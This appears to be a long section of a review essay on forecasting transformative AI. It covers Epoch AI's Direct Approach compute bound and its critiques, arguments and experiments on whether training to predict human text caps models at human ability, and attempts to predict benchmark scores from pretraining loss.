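The 10,000-token case implies a model with about 5 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the 3 × 10¹⁴ in Cotra's median model, although the calculation uses no data about the brain. It also implies about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens of training text, more than 25,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The bound therefore assumes that far more suitable data is available than any developer has used, and that the scaling law holds for nine more orders of magnitude of compute. The refitted Chinchilla constants would lower the requirement by a little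 over two orders of magnitude.

Barnett and Besiroglu used ranges instead of single values. Averaging the guesses of Epoch staff, they put the 15th and 85th percentiles at

- 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown factor;
- 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the required length.

The medians of these two distributions are about 53 and 21,000 tokens. Combined with the published constants, they give a median requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP. The middle 70% of the distribution runs from roughly 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP, and the middle 90% covers 23 orders of magnitude. Nearly all of this width comes from two numbers that the staff guessed. Barnett had criticised Cotra's report as uninformative because its distribution spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but his own is about as wide, even with the scaling law held fixed.

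He did claim two advantages that don't depend on the width. The method has fewer free parameters than the biological anchors, and researchers can test it before transformative AI arrives. For instance, they could use it to calculate how much compute a program should need to match people at tic-tac-toe, chess or Go, then compare the results with the compute those programs used. If the figures agreed, that would help show what length of indistinguishable play amounts to mastery, though a good length for chess is little guide to the right one for research.

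Barnett's personal estimate was narrower than the distribution. He took about 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and put his central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵, using 2022 algorithms. He also thought the framework would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, but that the existing models were probably worse.

### An upper bound that became a date

Sempere called the approach elegant but wanted its result labelled more carefully, as a forecast of an upper bound on compute, conditional on the scaling law continuing and on several simplifications. Such a bound alone is not enough to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

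Epoch AI nevertheless built an interactive model that turned the bound into a probability for each year. The model projects the supply of compute much as Cotra's did. It adjusts the requirement twice before comparing it with supply.

The first adjustment deals with the several percent of the distribution below 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount of compute developers had already used by 2023 without getting transformative AI. The model treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose yearly rate rises with the compute of the largest training runs, so years without it are the strongest evidence against low requirements and weaker evidence against slightly higher ones. Simply cutting off the distribution below 10²⁵ would make the probability jump implausibly from zero just below that point to a substantial amount just above it.

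The second adjustment, which Epoch AI added in July 2023, concerns the upper bound. It multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, and one of 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. The median requirement, 10³⁵, falls by nearly three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI reasoned that somebody may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people, but it doubted that the bound was more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of the same general type remained dominant. The fraction 5/7 is consistent with that opinion, but Epoch AI did not derive it from anything.

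With these adjustments the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. (The page describing the model lists the constant A as 306, where Hoffmann and colleagues had 406. Using 306 would cut the requirement by a little more than half, a trivial error by the standards of the other inputs.)

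The forecast date was less stable than the compute requirement. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* recorded a median of 2036 from the default settings in 2023, and 2065 with superforecasters' slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its own estimates of both growth rates.

Epoch AI stated that the tool's output did not represent its authors' considered views. In Epoch AI's 2023 essay on the compute-based framework, Barnett gave transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043, which is much more cautious than the tool's median of 2029. Readers who took that median as Epoch's forecast therefore misunderstood both whose view it was and what kind of quantity it was based on.

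The more wasteful imitation is, the looser the bound. Training a model to match human text doesn't reward it for finding a better method that no human uses. Liu calculated what this route would cost at 2023 prices with no further gains in algorithms. With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4's output would pass as human for about 170 tokens. Extending that to a 4,000-word paper would take two billion times GPT-4's compute, which would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT trained only on web text. Barnett had already conceded that the bound from his method might be far above the true requirement, which could make it fairly useless.

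### What an average over tokens conceals

The reducible loss is an average, so two models with the same loss can fail in very different ways. Sempere raised the case of a model whose output is almost always indistinguishable from a person's but is occasionally obviously machine-made, as AI-generated images of hands used to be.

A model could match human writing perfectly except that one token in a hundred, on average, is something no human would ever write. This would add only 0.01 nats to its loss. Loss is measured on human text, where those tokens never occur, so it rises only because the model gives them 1% of its probability. By the formula, an ideal judge needs 175 tokens to identify the model. The judge would actually catch it at its first slip and need only about 90, so the formula is off by a factor of two. Sempere didn't expect this assumption to introduce much error either. The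 slowdown factor makes the error much larger. At a slowdown of 50, the formula predicts that the model will go undetected for almost 9,000 tokens, but any reader who recognises the slip will catch it after about a hundred.

The opposite case is more damaging to the premise. Suppose each scientific paper depends on one step, which experts get right 95% of the time and the model gets right half the time, and that the model and the experts write identically otherwise. Averaged over a paper's 5,600 tokens, the difference is less than 0.0001 nats per token. An ideal judge would have to read two to four papers on average to be 90% sure which one wrote them, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would have to read more than a hundred. If the model's text only has to be indistinguishable over the length of one paper, this model counts as a competent scientist even though half of its papers are wrong.

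Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reuse the sequential test to ask how many tokens a judge needs to tell which of two models predicts text better. They argue that cheap models will become hard to distinguish from expensive ones, but acknowledge that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in ability. They add that the judge would need fewer tokens if the test focused on specialised knowledge instead of a random sample of text.

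A defender of the Direct Approach can answer by requiring a longer stretch of indistinguishable text, and the upper part of Epoch's range, at 141,714 tokens, already covers about 25 papers. Requiring more text protects the bound but makes it much looser. Convergence Analysis, a research group that tested the model in 2024, found that requiring ten times the length moved the model's median from 2033 to 2057.

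### Which text, and which floor

The Chinchilla constants describe mostly web pages and books, while the forecast concerns scientific papers. In the discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, one reader asked what would happen if developers had already used all existing scientific papers. Further training on other text might keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science. Barnett agreed that he would prefer a scaling law for scientific text and said he did not have one.

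Another reader questioned whether text is stationary, because what a scientist writes next depends on laboratory events that don't appear in the preceding tokens. This reader thought the assumption probably made the forecast too early, and that fields where a model can easily act and see the results, such as code and mathematics, would advance sooner than others. Sempere also wondered whether texts that report new discoveries fit the assumption. A third reader objected that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that reproduces the existing distribution might only restate what people already know. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write new poems, and that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches. He accepted that such a model might not transform the world immediately, since science also requires experiments.

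Another reader objected that the fitted floor, E, need not equal the entropy of the text. This objection has the largest numerical effect. Barnett answered that the two should be equal if the family of models is broad enough, but he granted that a limited context window, among other things, probably prevents this.

The calculation fails if the true entropy of text is even slightly below the fitted floor. Suppose it is 0.01 nats per token lower. As compute grows, the loss approaches the floor, but the KL divergence never falls below 0.01. The ideal judge then never needs more than 1.76 / 0.01, or about 176 tokens, so k-performance stops rising at 176 times the slowdown factor. At a slowdown of 50, the limit is 8,800 tokens, which is enough for an average paper, but no amount of compute will raise k-performance to 10,000.

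The floor is not known nearly that well, since the refit's standard error alone is 0.03 nats. If the true entropy were that far below the floor, k-performance at a slowdown of 50 would stop growing at about 2,900 tokens, below the 15th percentile of the length that Epoch's staff thought necessary. Scaling up imitation would then provide no upper bound for most of the lengths in their range.

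## Does learning to predict human text cap ability at the human level?

The Direct Approach treats a model as having an expert's ability if its text passes for an expert's. A common argument is that human ability is also the most that training on human text can produce. If that were right, no amount of compute used to lower the loss could produce AI that outperforms the best people.

### The case for a cap

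AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects the usual argument for a cap: people wrote the training text, so the model can't get much smarter than the smartest of them.

The training objective seems to support a cap at the human level. Suppose that people who answer a certain question online get it right 70% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats on the answer. A model that is 99% sure of the right answer has an average loss of 1.39 nats. Training therefore penalises the model for being right more often than the people who answered.

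Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state the argument as a theorem in *Transcendence*. They assume that each training example is equally likely to have come from any of several experts, and that a reward measures how good each answer is. The model with the lowest possible loss then reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, the same as that of an expert picked at random. This cannot exceed the best expert's expected reward and is usually lower.

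The theorem holds even with unlimited data and a network that can represent anything. But it applies only if the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, and if nothing in the question indicates which expert is likely to answer it.

Even if learning to predict human text capped the quality of a model's work, it would not limit the model's speed. A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* estimated that people take six or seven orders of magnitude longer to produce a scientific paper than a model would take to write one.

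### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky answers the argument for a cap by claiming that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it did.

One of his examples uses a hash function, a calculation that scrambles text into a code. Computing the code is quick, but with a good hash function nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Suppose a web page lists codes, each followed by the eight random letters that produced it. The author chose the letters, ran the function and pasted the code in front. A model reads the code first, so to predict the letters it has to reverse the function or guess among 209 billion possibilities, and guessing gives it a loss of 26 nats every time.

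Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A scientist writing the results section of a paper has already seen the results, but a model has to predict them from the methods. AGI Friday gives the example of doctors writing up their cases. Authors may also spend hours revising a passage, while a model gets a fixed number of processing steps for each token.

Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes more knowledge than making it, because the predictor has to know about that person and often has to know the right answer too. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

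He concluded that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", and several readers objected. One pointed out that human tasks have no fixed level of difficulty either, since cleverer people do them better. Another argued that the comparison depends on how well the model has to predict, because predicting well enough to function as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. Most of the critics accepted the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

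Training may reward an ability without producing it. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers, another of his examples. Partial progress towards reversing a strong hash function brings no reward, so gradient descent cannot learn to do it gradually. The reward may also be tiny if an ability only helps with rare kinds of text, which barely affect the average loss. Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason to expect progress to stop at the human level, but it does not show which abilities will exceed that level.

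Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether models can predict the results reported in papers. They took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a substantially different but coherent result. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Fifteen models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%.

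The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well as the wording of the result. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Base models beat the versions tuned for conversation, which suggests the ability came from learning to predict text.

The result is limited evidence against a cap because picking the true finding out of two is much easier than designing the experiment that produced it. Models with 7 billion parameters also did about as well as larger ones, which usually have a lower loss, so the test does little to help forecasters convert loss into ability. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports a smaller but clear lead for models on 100 abstracts that GPT-4 had altered, though it relies on the same group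 of neuroscientists.

### What a model has learned and what it shows

A model that has learned more than the people who wrote its training text knew will still write like them if it samples typical text, so its ordinary output can fail to show how much it has learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models to the brain, which one theory in neuroscience says learns by predicting its next sensory input. People use what they learn this way for much more than prediction.

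In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel put the argument for a cap to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, he said, but the model could extrapolate from the people whose writing it was trained on. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever answered that predicting people well requires understanding the thoughts and ideas behind what they write. He said this understanding should carry over to an imaginary person of far greater ability, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

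Training never checks this extrapolation, which weakens the argument. The data contain no text by the imaginary person, so the model's loss is the same whether or not it represents that person accurately. If asked to write as a genius, the model might produce what ordinary writers imagine a genius would say.

There is better evidence that a model playing a weak character can keep knowledge the character lacks. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the chess move a player of a given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a higher one.

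Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It reached 80.0% even when they retrained that layer using only the network's activity at the highest rating. At low ratings, the network still had most of what it needed to play these positions well.

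Maia-2 learned from both strong and weak players, so this experiment cannot show that a model learns more than its best source knew. Jiao and colleagues also say the experiment does not establish that language models work the same way.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues found that changing how a model samples can make it exceed all its sources. The temperature setting controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near zero makes the model choose its most likely answer almost every time.

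Suppose three players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays no better than they do. At 0.5 it finds the best move 57% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because all three sometimes choose it, while only one player makes each mistake.

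To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on the written moves of games from Lichess, a chess website. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks were given no board, rules or ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

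At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for the weaker one. The networks surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment.

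The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If all three players in the example fell for the same trap, the model would give that mistake a probability of 60%, and at a low temperature it would make it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes some random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. To support this, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits.

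That measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position occurs only once. The network may also have limited performance, since training on two different sets of games led to about the same rating, and 50 million parameters is small for a model that has to keep track of an unseen board.

These networks play better than the players they learned from, but many people are rated above 1500, and the networks do not approach the best human play. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

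### Combining what different authors know

Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, but the theorem assumes that all authors are equally likely to write about any given topic. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can benefit from authors' specialization without lowering the temperature.

If two authors are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, each scores 50% on a test divided equally between the fields. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field and 10% of the text about the other's, a model that reproduces this mixture is right 90% of the time.

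Abreu and colleagues tested several such effects with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so the model could not have learned the facts in earlier training. In one test, 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their text and sampled at zero temperature answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

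They also asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born, when one expert knows who founded the company and another knows where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions, compared with 20% for a method that used simple shortcuts. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60%.

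The model did more than remove errors, because it gave correct answers that none of its sources could have given. Many discoveries consist of connecting facts that different people already knew. But every answer in the experiment followed from two stated facts, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### The 2026 mathematics results and a cleaner test

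In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written down the solutions, so the systems could not have copied them from human text. Pretraining may have limits, but the full training process does not cap AI systems at what people have already worked out.

But these results do not isolate the effect of prediction. Developers had also trained the systems with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct proof whether or not a person would have written it, and the systems could search through many attempts. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that by 2024 the question of what pure text prediction can do already had little practical importance, because developers were using so many other training methods. The question still matters for forecasts that use pretraining loss as their bridge variable.

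A cleaner test would train a model only to predict text by authors whose highest level of skill is known, then measure it on a task with an independent standard of success. The chess experiments come close to this. A similar experiment could test Sutskever's argument directly by training a model like Maia-2 on games between players rated below 1500, with their ratings attached, and then prompting it to play like someone rated 2000.

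A model tested on whether it can repeat a famous scientific discovery may simply remember the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the names were left in and 48% when they were disguised, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered only five episodes, and the score also fell on two that the researchers had constructed as controls, so recall may not fully explain the drop.

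Training only on old text avoids much of this problem. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on text from before 1931. Simon Willison highlights a question they take from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

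Such a test works only if later text is kept out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that historical models generally stay within their cutoff dates when researchers measure the probability the models assign to later events, but that this measure cannot rule out leaks. Failure would also be weak evidence of a cap, because a small model trained on a limited supply of old text may fail for other reasons.

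*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes unsolved problems as the strongest test, provided that researchers record the question, the system's configuration and any human contributions before they know the result. The system would also have to be a base model without reinforcement learning to isolate the effect of learning to predict text.

### What a forecaster may assume

A forecaster may treat human-like text as a sufficient sign of human ability, subject to the problems with judges and averages that affect the Direct Approach, but not as a limit on ability. For example, the chess models imitate their teachers most closely at a temperature of 1, while near zero they play better but are easier to tell apart from their teachers. In the three-player example, the model always finds a move that the players find only 40% of the time, so an ideal judge would identify it within a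 few such positions.

The model's k-performance would therefore fall as its play improved, and no value of k-performance represents superhuman ability. Forecasting superhuman ability requires a different bridge variable that scores answers by whether they are correct.

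## 2020 to 2025: attempts to predict benchmark results from loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, so a model gets credit for a correct answer even if a person would have answered differently. If loss predicted benchmark scores, a forecaster could use a scaling law to predict a future training run's loss, then use that loss to predict its scores. Researchers have tried this since GPT-3 came out in 2020, with mixed results.

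### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used OpenAI's published benchmark results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models to project how larger models would perform. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so extrapolating from model size alone would have understated the gains from scaling. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against loss and used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute each further drop in loss would require.

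The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden put them on one scale:

normalised score = (score − score from guessing) / (best possible score − score from guessing)

For example, a model that gets 55% on a four-option test with a best possible score of 95% has a normalised score of 30/70, or 0.43. Finnveden assumed the best possible score was about 5% higher than the human score where one existed, but he had to guess for translation.

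Most categories improved at a similar, steady rate as loss fell. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat at first and then rose sharply, while scores on a set of questions written to fool language models barely improved until the full-sized GPT-3. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that start near the score from guessing, steepen, and level off near the maximum. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the sigmoids to be somewhat pessimistic, but called this speculation.

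On these curves, near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, costing about $1 billion. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He guessed that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would bring the cost down to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. Under the scaling law he used, three orders of magnitude would reduce GPT-3's loss from about 1.8 nats per token to 1.2, and five or six would reduce it to between 0.9 and 1.0.

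Those losses are well below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated for their own text and tokenizer. Finnveden had allowed for a floor, but he expected scores to keep improving with compute even after the loss began to level off, because he thought the reducible part of the loss was steadily related to the reducible part of the benchmark error.

Finnveden expected a model with near-optimal scores to automate customer service and much of a personal assistant's work, but probably not most human economic activity, and he did not equate such scores with transformative AI. The scores could also inform Cotra's model, which assumes that a network needs about the same number of parameters for short tasks as for long ones. The network size at which the benchmarks would saturate was close to the median in her report, and he counted this as some evidence for it.

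### How the projection held up

In 2022 Google released PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Finnveden's follow-up, *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), added it to the chart without refitting the curves, and PaLM's average score was on the trend. The model did better than projected on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and worse on factual questions and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from the model's size and data. He also noted that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend, and that the weights in the average were arbitrary.

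When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI reported its results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. Their average was again about on trend, on a version of the chart that used the Chinchilla law. GPT-4 nearly saturated all four, although Epoch AI estimates that it used only about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. Finnveden had written that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, so GPT-4 needed less raw compute for these four than he expected. Better training methods probably explain part of the difference. GPT-4 did not transform the economy, which also fits his expectations, but it means that the date when these benchmarks saturate is of little use for predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

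In the discussion of the PaLM chart, Finnveden estimated how much the Chinchilla result raised the compute requirement of Cotra's neural network anchor. The median in his replica of her model rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, a delay of more than six years at the growth rate Cotra assumed after 2025. The same result moved the dates from benchmark extrapolation earlier. One reader guessed a saving of two orders of magnitude. Finnveden did not accept the reader's method, but he could not calculate a better figure because he could not compare the two scaling laws' measures of loss.

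### The two-step method

Developers have since turned this kind of projection into a routine. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 3 team among its users. They first fit a curve that predicts loss from compute. The loss in question is often the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions, which is closer to the task than loss on general text. They then fit a second curve that predicts accuracy from loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual sigmoid, which we can write as

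accuracy = c + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, a is the room for improvement above it, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness.

Suppose a four-option test has c = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2.0 and k = 20. (These numbers are invented.)

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.20 | 26% |
| 2.05 | 45% |
| 2.00 | 62.5% |
| 1.95 | 80% |
| 1.80 | 99% |

If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.00 and is off by 0.05, the error in loss is only 2.5%, but accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 80%. At a loss of 2.20, the same error would change accuracy by about two percentage points. The forecast of accuracy is therefore much less certain than the forecast of loss near the midpoint, where a model goes from failing a test to passing it.

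The method can still work well on average. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) pooled 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and found that overall scores on two large collections of tests followed an S-curve fairly smoothly across five orders of magnitude of compute. For individual tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that logistic curves fitted to loss predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56%. A neural network trained to predict the same scores had an average error of 1.99%. Its inputs were the model's loss on each token, instead of a single average, and the model's accuracy so far.

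The first step can also fail if the models are small. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a badly tuned one gives a misleading point on the curve.

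Some researchers predict benchmark results without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* proposes a power law directly relating training compute to the logarithm of accuracy, for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. This avoids adding up the errors of two fits, but it still requires scores on the benchmark being predicted.

### Evidence that equal loss brings equal scores

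Finnveden considered it a crucial assumption that a small model trained on a lot of text does as well on benchmarks as a large model trained on less, if both predict text equally well. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and scored each one on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. When they plotted score against loss, the points for models of different sizes lay on the same curve.

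On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb. These four were MMLU (exam questions in subjects from history to law), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Researchers call such jumps emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined them as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Du and colleagues defined them by loss instead of size, because a small model can acquire the same ability if it trains for long enough.

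Other researchers had argued that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises gradually from 20% to 30%, its accuracy may jump when that answer becomes the most likely one. Du and colleagues therefore also tracked this probability on MMLU and C-Eval. It stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2, so the scoring rule does not explain the threshold, at least on these tests.

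The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, but they found much the same pattern in Meta's LLaMA models, using numbers read from published charts. The exception was that early in training, the largest model did worse than its loss implied. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of 14 to 600 million parameters fall on a single curve for each task, whether the developers repeated the training text or paraphrased it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues call the pattern the perplexity–capability correspondence, and cite earlier evidence that it holds across architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

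In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between loss and benchmark scores across models from different developers, trained on different data. They measured the loss of 31 public models in bits per character, so that differences between tokenizers would not affect the comparison. They gave every model the same length of context and used web pages, code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The models' average scores on 12 benchmarks were almost a linear function of their loss, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

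The linear relationship was clear only when the text used to measure loss matched the task. Loss on computer code was a much weaker predictor of general knowledge scores, and loss on web pages was a much weaker predictor of mathematics scores. Huang and colleagues also excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics fit, because their training data seemed to include some of the test questions and they scored higher than their loss implied.

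A straight line can fit with the S-curve, because the middle of the S-curve is nearly straight. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out models too weak to do the tasks, so their data cover that middle section and don't show where an ability first appears.

### Equal loss with different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models that predict text equally well but differ in ability. They generated text from three sources with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss almost reached it. They then tested how well a simple classifier could do a new task using each model's internal activity. Among models with nearly the same loss, the classifier did better with larger ones, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.

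They also trained a model with an extra objective meant to make it less useful without changing its predictions. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for the normally trained model, but its accuracy on one task was 83.1% instead of 89.9%. A classifier that used the true probabilities, which have the lowest possible loss of 3.196, reached only 71.2%. Two models can thus make the same predictions but represent information in different ways, some of which are easier to reuse.

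This evidence has limited relevance to ordinary forecasts because the effect was strongest for models with almost no reducible loss left, and large language models were still far from that point. Liu and colleagues also trained their models further or added a classifier, while Du and colleagues only prompted theirs. But the Direct Approach extrapolates to the region where the effect was strongest, with a reducible loss below 0.01 nats in the 10,000-token case. In that region, two models could produce text that is equally hard to distinguish from human writing and still differ in what they could do after further training.

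On real tasks, problems with these predictions start much earlier. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments and found that scores on only 18 (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

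Small changes in method could also change the result. Researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. Which models seemed better at answering questions about a passage depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

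The 39% counts only the tasks that pass the straight-line test, and loss may matter on others too. A task with a sudden jump fails that test, but an S-curve may fit it well once there are models on both sides of the jump. Some tasks may have looked trendless only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, as Lourie, Hu and Cho found for one test in the second group's data. Averages over many tasks are also smoother than results on individual tasks, which is one reason Epoch AI and Huang and colleagues got tidier results and later forecasters preferred composite indices. But an average is not a reliable guide to one particular ability.

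### Why multiple-choice scores lose track of loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. The next step compares that probability with those of the other options. The model gets a point if the correct option has the highest probability and otherwise gets none.

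At each stage they measured how closely each question's result correlated with training compute. On a benchmark of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the comparison with the other options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final all-or-nothing step lowered the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

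Comparing the correct answer with the wrong ones makes accuracy harder to predict from loss, because the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right. If one of them has 0.6, it gets the question wrong. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases, so no curve that uses only this loss can predict both results.

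Such differences do not necessarily cancel out over a whole benchmark. As models improve, they also tend to give more probability to plausible wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by orders of magnitude. They suggested predicting the probability of each wrong answer separately for each question, but did not know whether these predictions would hold at larger scales.

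The test's format causes this problem, and a forecaster can reduce it by scoring the probability of the right answer instead. The problem does not explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, which remained when they used that scoring method.

### Known tasks and untried abilities

Developers can predict a benchmark score from loss when they already have models on both sides of the steep part of the curve, all trained on similar data, because they are interpolating between known results. It is much harder to predict the loss at which models will first acquire an ability that none of them has yet.

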